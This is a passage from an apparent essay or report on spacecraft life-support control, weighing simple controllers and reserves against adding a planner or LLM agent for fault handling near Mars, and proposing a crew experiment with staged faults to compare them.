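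Boulanger and Jones's argument is strongest for normal operation. Simple controllers have kept the station's air fit to breathe, but flight controllers in Houston dealt with the faults. Near Mars, the crew or the software would have to do that work. Reserves also add mass, and Jones accepts that systems that recycle more and store less would need more capable control. A higher layer of control did help in one small case, the water plant's tube-cleaning scheduler.

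No one has shown that simple control is reliable enough without mission control, either. An experiment could give one group of crews simple controllers, alarms and paper procedures, and give another group the same controllers with a planner or LLM agent above them. Both groups would face the same staged faults, some of them at night, without outside help, and the researchers would count how often the air went outside its limits. If the second group did no better, Boulanger and Jones would be right for that habitat, and the agency could spend the money on a larger cabin and another spare carbon dioxide remover.
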